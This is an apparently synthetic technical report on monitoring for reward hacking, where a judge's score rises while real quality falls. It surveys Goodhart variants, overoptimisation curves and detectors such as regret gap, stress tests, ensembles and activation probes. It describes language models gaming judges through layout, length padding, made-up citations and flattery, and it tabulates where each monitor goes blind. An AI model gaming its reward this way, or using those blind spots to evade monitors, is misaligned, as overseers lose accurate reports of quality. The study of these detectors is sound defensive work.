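# Adaptive thresholds for detecting when metrics improve while quality falls

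## How a score and the quality it stands for come apart

Organisations often cannot measure what they care about, so they measure something close to it. A school inspectorate counts exam passes, a hospital regulator counts days on a waiting list, and a company that trains a language model uses a second model to score its answers. When people or a training algorithm work to raise the score, it can keep improving after the quality it stands for has begun to fall. A monitor can detect this by collecting independent evidence of quality, comparing it with the score over time, and raising an alarm when the gap between them exceeds a threshold. The threshold is adaptive if the monitor recomputes it from recent data, the amount of evidence so far, or the record of past behaviour. Most work on the problem comes from machine learning and statistics, though economists and social scientists described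 it first.

### Proxy, quality and gap

The *proxy* is the measured score. The *target quality* is what people want the score to stand for, which they measure only occasionally, because doing so is expensive, or not at all. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a system has been optimised for the proxy. In training, the number of update steps is a rough measure of this pressure. When a system writes several candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the measure is the number of candidates. A *judge* is a model or program that scores an agent's outputs.

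Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes the event to be detected as a pair of inequalities. Let $\hat J_t$ be the system's average proxy score at step $t$ and $J_t$ its average quality. Then

$$\hat J_{t+1} > \hat J_t \quad \text{and} \quad J_{t+1} < J_t .$$

The proxy rises between two steps while quality falls. The *onset* is the point from which the proxy keeps rising while quality levels off or falls.

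Checking for a rising metric and falling quality misses some failures. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for the model's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0% because it copied the judge's preferred vocabulary. Precision at identifying defects, the system's actual job, did not change, so the gain was worthless even though quality had not fallen. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots trained on visual rewards, reports that overall task success rose while one specific failure became more common, which an average of quality also hides. The failures a detector can find depend on what its builders chose to count as quality.

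The *gap* is the proxy minus the target quality, $g_t = \hat J_t - J_t$, and it means little unless both are on the same scale. Suppose people grade quality out of 100 and a judge scores out of 10. The judge's average rises from 8.0 to 8.6 while quality falls from 80 to 77. The raw gap goes from −72 to −68.4, which is hard to interpret. Multiplying the judge's scores by ten puts both on the same scale, and the gap then goes from 0 to 9.

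A judge that always scores five points too high has a constant gap of 5, which does no harm because adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. The useful quantity is therefore the gap minus its starting value, $g_t - g_0$, which Wahi recommends for separating a judge's original miscalibration from whatever optimisation has added. This subtraction does not correct a stretched scale, however. If a judge awards two points for every point of real improvement, an agent that improves by three points widens the gap by three, and a monitor that tracks only the gap will raise an alarm even though quality has improved. The monitor therefore has to track both the score and the quality, as well as the difference between them.

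### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general observation is called Goodhart's law. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The American psychologist Donald Campbell made much the same criticism of social indicators, including exam scores.

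None of these wordings explains how the measure fails, which matters when building a detector. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In the *regressional* variant the proxy is quality plus noise, so picking the highest scores picks out lucky noise along with high quality. MIRI's *New paper* (2018), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses basketball: height helps, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who is shorter. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the arithmetic for normally distributed quality and noise. The share of each extra proxy point that is real equals

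$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})} .$$

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, the share is 0.8, and a ten-point rise in the proxy comes with an eight-point rise in quality and a two-point rise in the gap. In this case the gap grows without limit even though quality never falls, so a widening gap alone is not evidence of onset.

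A weakening correlation between proxy and quality does not necessarily mean that quality is falling. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) consider the case where quality and the proxy's error are both normally distributed and quality varies more than the error. They prove that as selection gets stricter, the correlation among the top-scoring options shrinks to zero while quality keeps rising. They call this case benign.

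*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the effect of optimizing a proxy depends on the tails of its error, meaning how often the proxy is wildly wrong. Optimizing harder eventually becomes nearly useless if the tails are thin, and harmful if they are heavy enough. The paper's rule of thumb is that if score and goal correlate at 0.99 across all the options, choosing more strictly than the top 14% can be counterproductive, and taking the top 1% safely needs a correlation of 0.99995. By the same rule, even a respectable correlation of 0.9 between a judge and human graders in a validation study supports choosing no more strictly than roughly the top half.

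The *extremal* variant can occur without any noise. Optimisation pushes the system into a range where nobody has checked whether the score still tracks quality. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can handle. In language models the usual cause is length. Longer answers were better among the examples the judge was trained on, so it keeps rewarding length past the point where length helps. Agreement between score and quality measured before the agent's training therefore becomes out of date, and detection requires fresh grades on the agent's current outputs.

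Under the *causal* variant, proxy and quality rise together because a third factor drives both, and acting on that factor or directly on the proxy breaks the link. For example, students' results on two tests correlate partly because general test-taking skill helps with both. If a teacher drills test-taking, the relationship between the two tests weakens and further drilling may do little for learning. Both scores could still rise, so a monitor that used the second test to check the first could wrongly report no problem. Quality may also stay flat, in which case a detector that responds only to a fall will not trigger.

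The *adversarial* variant involves an agent with goals of its own. In the standard example, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Such agents respond to any measurement, including a monitor's. Gao and his co-authors left this variant out because they judged their 2022 models too weak to attempt it, and they warned that their results might not hold for models capable of it.

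### How quality moves as the pressure rises

Those results are still the reference point for how the divergence looks. Plotting quality against pressure requires many quality measurements, and human labels are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. A reward model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

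They measured pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the tuned model and the one it started from. To compute it, draw an answer from the tuned model, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the tuned model is to write it than the starting model was, and average over many answers. Identical models have a divergence of zero. The curves come out simplest in terms of the square root, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. For *best-of-n* sampling, where the system writes $n$ candidates and returns the one with the highest proxy score, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$ and the gold score follows

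$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

For reinforcement learning, where training changes the model itself, it follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly further optimization erodes it. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mostly to the extremal variant, and find that $\beta$ shrinks smoothly as the proxy model gets larger. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

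Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ in the best-of-n formula. Quality is $d - 0.1d^2$, its slope is $1 - 0.2d$, and the slope reaches zero at $d = 5$, where quality is 2.5. For the proxy, assume a straight line of slope 1. (Gao and colleagues found proxy scores roughly linear in $d$ but could not fit them well.)

| Distance $d$ | Proxy | Quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
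| 4 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Nothing in the proxy column marks the peak in quality at $d = 5$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the proxy column could be exactly the same, but quality would peak at $d = 10$. Two teams with identical dashboards could therefore be at different points on the curve, one at the peak and the other halfway to it. Neither could tell which without measuring quality, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come only from fitting the curve to those measurements. The gap column doesn't mark the peak either. The gap grows from the first step, and quality starts to fall when the gap begins to grow faster than the proxy. The curve is flat near the peak, so stopping at $d = 4$ or $d = 6$ lowers quality by only 0.1 from its maximum, but finding the peak takes precise measurement.

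The coefficients are round numbers chosen to simplify the arithmetic. A distance of 5 corresponds to a divergence of 25, which best-of-n would need about 200 billion candidates to reach, whereas 60,000 candidates reach a distance of about 3.2. Distances also do not transfer between methods, because reinforcement learning requires far more divergence for the same improvement, so a team cannot take a safe value of $d$ from a best-of-n experiment and apply it to a reinforcement learning run.

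Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that expected quality has at most one turning point for a family of selection methods that includes best-of-n. Quality can therefore improve throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover. The last case is difficult for a monitor, because an early fall looks the same whether or not quality will recover. The theorem covers only selection among candidates, so quality may change direction more than once during a training run.

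Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data behind the proxy but found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. With $M$ pairwise comparisons in the training data and a divergence budget of $K$, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)} .$$

Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, more pressure brings no gain and risks a decline. The safe amount of pressure therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles it and raises the attainable gain by about 40%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the formula fitted the peak gold scores with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. A plain $\log M$ fitted that proxy almost as well,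 at 0.990, so the square root is less certain than the logarithm.

This lets a team scale its optimisation budget to its data in advance instead of guessing. The team still cannot calculate where its own peak lies, because the constants depend on factors such as how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another, which nobody knows for a real system. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, using preferences supplied by a model. They have not tested human preferences or actual policy training.

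A training run in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern without a synthetic gold model. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on medical questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A cheap judge model marked which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share met. Every 20 steps, the researchers also tested the model on 1,000 separate medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians. Both the training judge and a stronger model from another developer graded these answers.

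At first both scores rose. Around step 240 the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to decline, while the training judge's score on the same answers climbed on to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 points to 44. By step 600, after 360 further steps of apparent progress, the model was worse than it had been at step 240. A parallel run on science questions fell much harder, losing about 22 points from its peak. (The paper's title refers to its remedy, which drops a random part of the rubric at each step. Dropping about half of it lifted the medical score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%.)

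Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed difference in taste between the two judges cannot explain the result, because a fixed bias shifts a curve up or down by a constant and does not bend it. The stronger judge's errors could still change as the model's style changes, so they also examined the answers. Late responses were full of repeated headers and placeholder lists that satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. The evidence is good, though it comes from single runs and relies on a judge that is itself only a better proxy. The 29-point gap was present while the model was still improving, so a monitor could have learned very little from its size alone.

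### A support agent over sixty days

This report uses an invented example to illustrate the methods. A company runs an agent that answers customer support conversations, and keeps tuning it to score higher with an automated judge. Each day, the judge gives each of the agent's 1,000 conversations a score out of 100, and people grade a random 50 of them on the same scale. Over 60 days, the judge's mean score rises from 80 to 86, while the mean human score falls from 80 to 77.

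| | Day 0 | Day 60 | Change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's mean | 80 | 86 | +0.10 |
| Human mean | 80 | 77 | −0.05 |
| Gap | 0 | 9 | +0.15 |

We assume that both lines are straight, so onset is at day 0. The problem is easy to see in the full table, but the company receives noisy data one day at a time, and three things make the problem hard to detect.

Quality is rarely measured. The company grades one conversation in twenty, and Yang and colleagues used their stronger judge only at intervals because it cost 20 times as much as the one they trained against. A fall of 0.05 points a day is too small to detect from one day's fifty grades, so detecting it takes weeks, during which customers get worse answers. Human grades are also an imperfect measure of quality. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

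Unlike a worn machine tool, which drifts regardless of how the factory inspects its parts, the support agent drifts because of the judge. Tuning makes the kinds of conversation that the judge overrates more common, so last quarter's figures on how well the judge agrees with people describe an earlier version of the agent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make a similar point about testing algorithms on fixed datasets, which cannot reveal changes that the algorithm itself causes once it is in use.

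Finally, the company checks its figures every morning, sixty times over the two months, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. A threshold that would suit a single comparison at the end of that period is therefore too loose for daily use. Waiting until the end would avoid this problem, but it would allow two months of decline.

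## Signals that a score has stopped tracking quality

The support company needs a statistic that changes when the judge's scores stop reflecting quality and otherwise stays steady. Most candidates either compare scores with grades or try to work without fresh grades. The second approach is cheaper but more likely to miss a failure.

### Comparing scores with grades

The most familiar statistic is a *rolling correlation*. Take the last $W$ outputs that have both a proxy score $x$ and a quality grade $y$, and compute

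$$\rho_t = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)}{\mathrm{sd}(x)\,\mathrm{sd}(y)} .$$

A correlation near 1 between score and quality means that outputs with higher scores also tend to be better, while a correlation near 0 means that a higher score doesn't indicate a better output. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) expect this correlation to weaken under strong optimisation, an example of the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

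Correlation measures whether the score ranks outputs correctly, so it misses any error that affects all outputs alike. Suppose people grade four conversations 70, 75, 80 and 85, and the judge gives them 79, 84, 89 and 94. The correlation is 1, yet the judge overrates every conversation by nine points, the same as the company's gap on day 60. If the overrating had grown equally for all conversations, the correlation would have stayed at 1 for the two months.

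The correlation between the judge's score and human grades can also fall when nothing is wrong. Suppose the judge's score equals quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 5, and quality itself has a standard deviation of 10. The correlation is $10/\sqrt{10^2+5^2} = 0.89$. If the agent then stops giving bad answers, conversations bunch near the top of the scale. Suppose this shrinks the standard deviation of quality to 3. The correlation drops to $3/\sqrt{3^2+5^2} = 0.51$, although the judge makes the same errors as before and customers get better service. (Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case works the same way, except that selection narrows the spread.) Plotting the mean and spread of the human grades next to the correlation usually shows whether the drop is harmless, because harmless bunching comes with a higher mean and a smaller spread.

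Small samples make these signals noisy. With fifty pairs, the measured correlation routinely falls anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.7 when the true correlation is 0.5.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tried rolling correlation and a second statistic, the *regret gap*, on a model that they deliberately trained to sound like a lawyer. They took Qwen3-8B and gave it yes-or-no questions from 16 tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning problems. The reward counted case citations, legal jargon and words, and ignored whether the answer was right. In the notation of the previous section, their regret gap is

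$$RG_t = \left[\hat J_t - \hat J_0\right] - k\left[J_t - J_0\right], \qquad k = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat J, J)}{\mathrm{Var}(J)} ,$$

where both series are smoothed averages and $k$ comes from a warm-up period at the start of training. The constant $k$ is an exchange rate, the number of proxy points that normally accompany one point of real improvement. It fixes the problem of a stretched scale: for the judge that awards two points for every real one, a three-point improvement gives a regret gap of $6 - 2 \times 3 = 0$.

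Training reduced the model's accuracy on 320 test questions from 0.500, no better than guessing, to 0.072. The decline began early. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy fell from 0.500 (42 correct answers) at step 15 to 0.440 at step 30 and 0.333 (28 correct answers) at step 45 of a 476-step run.

Rolling correlation gave no useful warning. With a window of 128 outputs, it stayed near zero throughout and finished at −0.02. Citations and length had never predicted correct legal answers, so an alarm set to trigger when the correlation fell would not have gone off. The low starting value was still a sign of trouble, and a team could have found it by measuring the correlation before training the model on that reward.

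The regret gap did rise, noisily, from 0 to 1.1 by the end of the run. Its weak point is the warm-up. Sahoo and Shenk estimated $k$ from the first 10% of training on the assumption that score and quality move together then, but all three of those early accuracy measurements fall within that period. The support agent shows how much harm this can do. Its judge's score rises by 0.10 a day from the first day while human grades fall by 0.05, so a warm-up fitted to those lines gives $k = -2$. On day 60 the regret gap is then

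$$6 - (-2)(-3) = 0,$$

and it is zero on every other day too. The formula has learned the failure as the normal exchange rate. A company can avoid this by estimating $k$ from older data, collected before anyone optimised against the judge.

The quality measure in the legal study also greatly understated the collapse. A correct answer earned +1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0. Before training, 50% of answers were right and 40% wrong, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards, 7.2% were right and 3.7% wrong, for an average of about 0.035. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, but the quality measure fell by less than 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, because the model had mostly stopped answering and so gave fewer wrong answers too.

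The whole loss of accuracy came from a drop in the share of responses with a readable answer, from 90% to 11%. The reward kept increasing with length beyond the 256 tokens (word fragments) that the model was allowed to write, so its responses filled the limit, and the yes or no was supposed to come on the last line. Sahoo and Shenk ran only one model with one random seed, and they cannot tell whether it learned to avoid committing itself or ran out of room. Either way, a daily count of missing answers would have exposed the problem without statistics or legal expertise.

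A score for how lawyerly a response looks was meant to warn of empty style, but it depended almost entirely on length, which the reward was already pushing up. The score climbed from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its ceiling, and became nearly identical for right and wrong answers. A check on whether citations had a plausible form did no better, since all 12 case names the program extracted after training passed it. A warning signal that shares features with the proxy rises with it, so each appears to confirm the other.

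### Rewriting answers to see what the judge rewards

A widening regret gap shows that something has gone wrong, but not what. Akter, Shihab and Sharma look for the cause by editing the agent's answers and scoring them again (*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, 2026). If an answer loses its high score when its bullet points become paragraphs, the judge was rewarding the bullet points.

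Their Evaluator Stress Test starts from an answer $y$ with judge score $\hat J(y)$. A program writes five versions that change only the layout, for example by removing headers or turning paragraphs into bullets, and keeps their length within 5% of the original. It writes another five that reword or condense the text and keep the layout. The two sensitivities are the average losses of score:

$$\Delta_{\text{format}} = \hat J(y) - \text{mean score of the layout versions},$$

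$$\Delta_{\text{content}} = \hat J(y) - \text{mean score of the reworded versions}.$$

The test then computes the share of the total loss that comes from layout,

$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{format}}}{\Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{content}} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It flags the answer if $G$ exceeds 0.6, a value that the researchers chose using answers that people had labelled. (A threshold that moves with recent values of $G$ did almost as well.) Suppose one of the support agent's answers scores 86, its layout versions average 80 and its reworded versions average 84. Then $G = 6/(6+2) = 0.75$, and the test flags it.

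Akter and colleagues describe $G$ as lying between 0 and 1, but that holds only if neither sensitivity is negative. In one of their own examples, an over-formatted answer has sensitivities of 0.31 and −0.12, which gives a $G$ of about 1.6. The test still flags that answer correctly. But if rewording had raised the score by 0.40, the denominator would have been negative and $G$ about −3.4, so the test would have passed an answer whose only advantage was its layout. Setting negative sensitivities to zero would fix this.

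A second problem seems harder to fix. The reworded versions are supposed to keep the meaning, so a judge that scored only meaning would barely change its score after either kind of edit, and $G$ would be a ratio of two small, noisy numbers. It would make sense to ignore $G$ unless the layout edits lower the answer's score by some minimum number of points.

The edits also need checking, because an edit that damages the meaning deserves a lower score. The test keeps an edit if a language model's numerical representations of the two texts are similar enough (a cosine similarity above 0.85) and a second model finds that each text implies the other with a probability above 0.7. About 94% of the layout edits and 92% of the rewordings pass. Human reviewers agreed that the meaning had survived in 87% of the edits they sampled. The false alarm rate is 6.2% with edits that meet the standard and 18.3%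 with layout edits that fail it. Stricter limits reduce false alarms to 3.1%, but the test then finds 71.3% of gamed answers instead of 78.6%.

The researchers tried the method on language models that they had trained on four tasks against two judges, with 1,200 examples labelled by people. They report a precision of 74.2%, meaning that about three in four flagged answers really had gamed the judge, and a recall of 78.6%, the share of gamed answers that the method flagged. These headline figures are identical to the results for a single combination, summarisation with GPT-4 as the judge. Elsewhere in the paper the overall figures are 71.7% and 75.2%. Both pairs also describe a system that combines the stress test with correlation tracking and a check for invalid reasoning. Removing the stress test lowers the system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.734 to 0.694. That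 is a useful contribution but a smaller one than the headline suggests. (In video games and simulated robots, where the edits alter things like the physics settings, a related system reached 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall.)

Precision also depends on how common gaming is, and about 17% of the labelled answers were gamed. At that rate, the support company, with 1,000 conversations a day, would see roughly 134 correct flags and 51 false ones. If only 20 conversations a day were gamed, as might happen soon after gaming begins, it would see about 16 correct flags and 61 false ones, so about four in five flags would be wrong. The daily number of flags would be more informative than the individual flags. It would average 62 with no gaming and 77 with 20 gamed conversations, a difference of about two standard deviations of the daily count.

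The test can only find gains that disappear when the layout changes. A made-up citation is still made up after someone turns the bullets into paragraphs. Akter and colleagues measured this blind spot with 150 examples each of three exploits that survive reformatting:

| Type of gaming | Found by stress test | Found by correlation tracking | Found by combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
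| Confident false statements | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with the user regardless | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Made-up citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

Correlation tracking catches most of what the stress test misses, because in those cases the judge keeps giving high scores to answers that people mark down. Correlation tracking is much weaker on layout, so there is a real case for running both. But the main attraction of the stress test is that it needs no new human grades once someone has set the threshold, and a company that uses correlation tracking to catch what the test misses has to keep paying for those grades.

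### Signals that need no fresh grades

Teams that train language models usually already have one signal that needs no labels, the KL divergence between the tuned model and the starting model. Logging it adds almost no overhead, but it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, and a harmful change can be very small.

Suppose the starting model produces some exploit with probability $q$, and the tuned model produces it with a probability $p$ that is much larger but still small, while otherwise behaving as before. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the resulting divergence as approximately

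$$p \log\frac{p}{q} .$$

If the support agent's use of a phrase that fools the judge rises from one conversation per million to 1% of conversations, the divergence is about $0.01 \times \ln(10{,}000) = 0.09$. Generating two answers and keeping the better one gives a divergence of 0.19. If the agent also starts ending every conversation with "Kind regards", which it used to do 1% of the time, that harmless habit adds $\ln(100) = 4.6$. This is fifty times as much as the exploit adds, so the sign-off would trigger an alarm based on total divergence.

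The more the proxy overrates a rare exploit, the more that exploit can distort the average score. If scores run from 0 to 100, an exploit in 1% of conversations can raise the mean by at most one point. If scores have no cap, the distortion can be unlimited. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not especially rare, a model can reach any average score while diverging arbitrarily little from the starting model.

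The proof makes larger and larger errors slightly more common. An error above $t$ has probability $1/t^2$ in the starting model and $1/t$ in the tuned one. Whatever the value of $t$, these errors add at least $t \times 1/t = 1$ to the tuned model's average score. The divergence between the two models is about $(\ln t)/t$, which is 0.23 for $t = 10$ and 0.007 for $t = 1{,}000$, and it approaches zero as $t$ grows.

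This is a result about what could happen, and the paper's own experiments give some reassurance. Two open reward models appeared to have light tails. The researchers also searched for text that one of them would overrate, and using their best find in 1% of answers would have cost about 13 units of divergence for a gain in average reward of roughly 0.02. Few exploits are that awkward to produce, however. In the legal study, all the model had to do was write more. The logged divergence went from 0.0009 at step 15 to 0.007 at step 45, as accuracy fell by 17 points. (Such logs often give an average per token. If these do, the divergence for a 150-token answer was about 1 at step 45, so anyone setting a limit should check the units first.)

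A second label-free signal is disagreement among several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds. The idea is that an answer that exploits a quirk of one model will get a high score from that model and ordinary scores from the others, so the variance of the five scores will be large. They built this into the reward itself by paying the agent

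$$\text{mean of the scores} - \lambda \times \text{variance of the scores},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. They had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate human disagreement. With these noisy labels, best-of-n selection on the mean score alone eventually made answers worse, while selection with the variance penalty did not. In reinforcement learning the penalty reduced the problem but removed it only in combination with a small penalty on KL divergence. A monitor can use the same variance as a warning, with no change to training. In Akter and colleagues' comparison, disagreement among reward models reached an F1 of 0.687, against 0.734 for their combined system.

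Disagreement reveals only the errors that the models do not share. Write the score from reward model $i$ as

$$R_i = \text{quality} + b + e_i ,$$

where $b$ is an error common to all the models and $e_i$ is specific to one. The variance across models depends on the $e_i$ alone, because $b$ cancels. If five judges give a conversation 85, 86, 86, 86 and 87 and people give it 77, the judges agree almost perfectly and are all about nine points too high. Adding more models does not help. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the loss from independent errors shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ unbiased models, but shared mistakes remain however many there are.

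Shared errors are common because teams tend to build their reward models from the same base model and the same preference data. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) documents five exploits that whole ensembles missed because every member gave higher scores to answers that used them. In one, a format found in only about 8% of the answers in the preference data spread to roughly half of all outputs. In another, responses doubled in length. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that optimisation is liable to find these shared errors in particular. Falling disagreement could therefore mean that the agent has moved to answers that are plainly good or to answers that all the judges overrate for the same reason.

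Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model that first compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, keeping what helps predict human preferences and discarding the rest. They then record where the language model's answers fall in this space before reinforcement learning, and check whether its later answers fall somewhere unusual.

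The method identifies unusual answers by their Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average in units of the normal spread in each direction. Suppose the normal answers have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation between the two. An answer four units from the average along the first axis has a distance of 0.4, which is ordinary, while an answer four units away along the second has a distance of 4. If the normal answers follow a bell curve, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, and with two dimensions only 1% of normal answers exceed 9.21. The second answer's squared distance is 16, so the method flags it.

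The monitor tracks the share of flagged answers. With 1,000 conversations a day and a 1% cutoff, the support company should expect about ten flags a day when nothing has changed. In Miao and colleagues' training runs, the share stayed low at first and then rose sharply, and the answers that GPT-4 identified as exploits were consistently among the outliers. They found this pattern with four language models and fifteen datasets.

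This evidence is broad but has weaknesses. GPT-4 identified the exploits from a list of known types, such as excessive caution and repetition, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar ones. The signal also depends on the special reward model. In a standard one, the outliers were scattered and did not reliably correspond to exploits, so a company cannot simply add this monitor to its existing judge. An agent that learns a good new way to answer customers could also look just as unusual as one that has learned an exploit.

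Other monitors read the agent's internal activations, the numbers its network computes while it writes. They need examples of cheating to learn from, but not quality grades for the agent's current outputs. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trained a classifier on two versions of a model, one tuned entirely on examples of reward hacking and one with none, then applied it to versions whose tuning data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. The probes in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) learn from labelled data in other domains, so a team doesn't have to collect examples of an exploit it hasn't yet discovered. However, they may miss a new exploit if its activations don't resemble those of the old ones. In Akter and colleagues' comparison, a probe reached an F1 of 0.651,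 below every other method except those that looked only at length or formatting.

### Averages that hide a group of users

All of these signals can look normal while service gets steadily worse for some users. Suppose 70% of the support company's conversations are simple and 30% are complex, and that tuning raises quality by 2 points in the simple ones and lowers it by 5 in the complex ones. Average quality changes by $0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 5 = -0.1$ points, which is too small to notice, and the judge's average score could be rising in both groups.

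Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, studies this problem in A/B tests, in which a company gives a change to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. Companies care about long-term results such as whether users stay, but often decide on the basis of early signs such as clicks. PROXIMA uses past tests to rate how far a company can trust such a proxy. It combines the correlation $\rho$ between the proxy's effects and the long-term effects, the share $D$ of tests in which the two effects have the same sign, and a *fragility rate* $F$. The fragility rate is the share of user segments in which the proxy moves in the opposite direction to the long-term result for all users. The overall rating is

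$$R = 0.6\,\frac{\rho + 1}{2} + 0.2\,D + 0.2\,(1 - F).$$

Amudala simulated 50 tests with advertising data from the company Criteo and 30 with KuaiRec, a dataset from a short-video service. The results for the best proxy were:

| | Criteo | KuaiRec |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled correlation, $(\rho+1)/2$ | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Same direction as long-term result, $D$ | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Fragility rate, $F$ | 0.13 | 0.68 |
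| Overall rating, $R$ | 0.80 | 0.62 |

On the video service (KuaiRec), the proxy pointed the right way overall in 97% of the tests but the "wrong" way in 68% of the segments. These simulations cannot show that the proxy would expose a harmful change, because the long-term effect was positive in all 50 Criteo tests and 29 of the 30 KuaiRec tests, and the proxy recommended launching all 80 changes. Launching everything by default would have led to the same decisions as PROXIMA, and so did choosing a proxy by correlation alone.

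The definition of fragility is also a problem if the aim is to find users for whom the proxy is misleading. It compares the proxy in a segment with the long-term result for all users, not with the long-term result in that segment. Suppose a change helps users overall but harms heavy users. If the proxy correctly falls among heavy users, PROXIMA marks the segment as fragile. If the proxy wrongly rises among them, it matches the overall result and PROXIMA does not mark the segment as fragile, although this is the dangerous case. Noise can also flip the sign in a small segment, and Amudala doesn't correct for the number of segments checked. With pure noise, the fragility rate would be about 50%.

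A monitor should therefore compare the score with quality inside the same segment. This requires more grading, because the support company's 50 daily grades include only about 15 for complex conversations, and a group that made up 2% of traffic would get one. Each extra segment also adds another chance of a false alarm. However, harm concentrated in one segment is much easier to detect this way. If individual grades have a standard deviation of 10, a week's grades for the complex conversations estimate their mean to within about two points, which is enough to detect a five-point fall that doesn't show in the overall average.

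### Costs and blind spots

The table assumes the judge's scores are already available. Human grading is usually the largest expense, so a company might compute the label-free signals for every conversation and reserve human grades for the paired signals.

| Signal | Cost | Labels needed | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling correlation | Little computing, continual grading | Grades for current outputs | Errors that raise all scores equally |
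| Regret gap | Little computing, continual grading | Grades for current outputs and from a period before onset | A failure already under way during the warm-up |
| Evaluator Stress Test | Ten extra judge scores per answer tested, plus audits of the edits | Labelled examples to set the threshold | Exploits that survive reformatting |
| Distance from the starting model | Almost none | None | Rare exploits and ones that need little change |
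| Disagreement among reward models | Training and running several models | Preference data, no fresh grades | Errors that all the models share |
| Outliers inside a reward model | Training a special reward model | Preference data, no fresh grades | Exploits that resemble normal answers |
| Probe of the agent's activations | Little computing, but access to the model's internals | Examples of cheating | Exploits unlike those examples |
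| Score and quality by segment | Many more grades | Grades for every segment | Groups that nobody thought to define |

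## Held-out checks and how repeated use weakens them

Most of these blind spots arise because a signal can't expose an error that it shares with the proxy. A *held-out check*, which is meant to avoid this, is a test, a set of tasks or a judge that nobody uses to optimise the agent. If the agent has really improved, the improvement should carry over to a different measure of the same quality. Similarly, a pupil who has learned algebra, rather than memorised the answers to last year's exam, can solve problems from another textbook.

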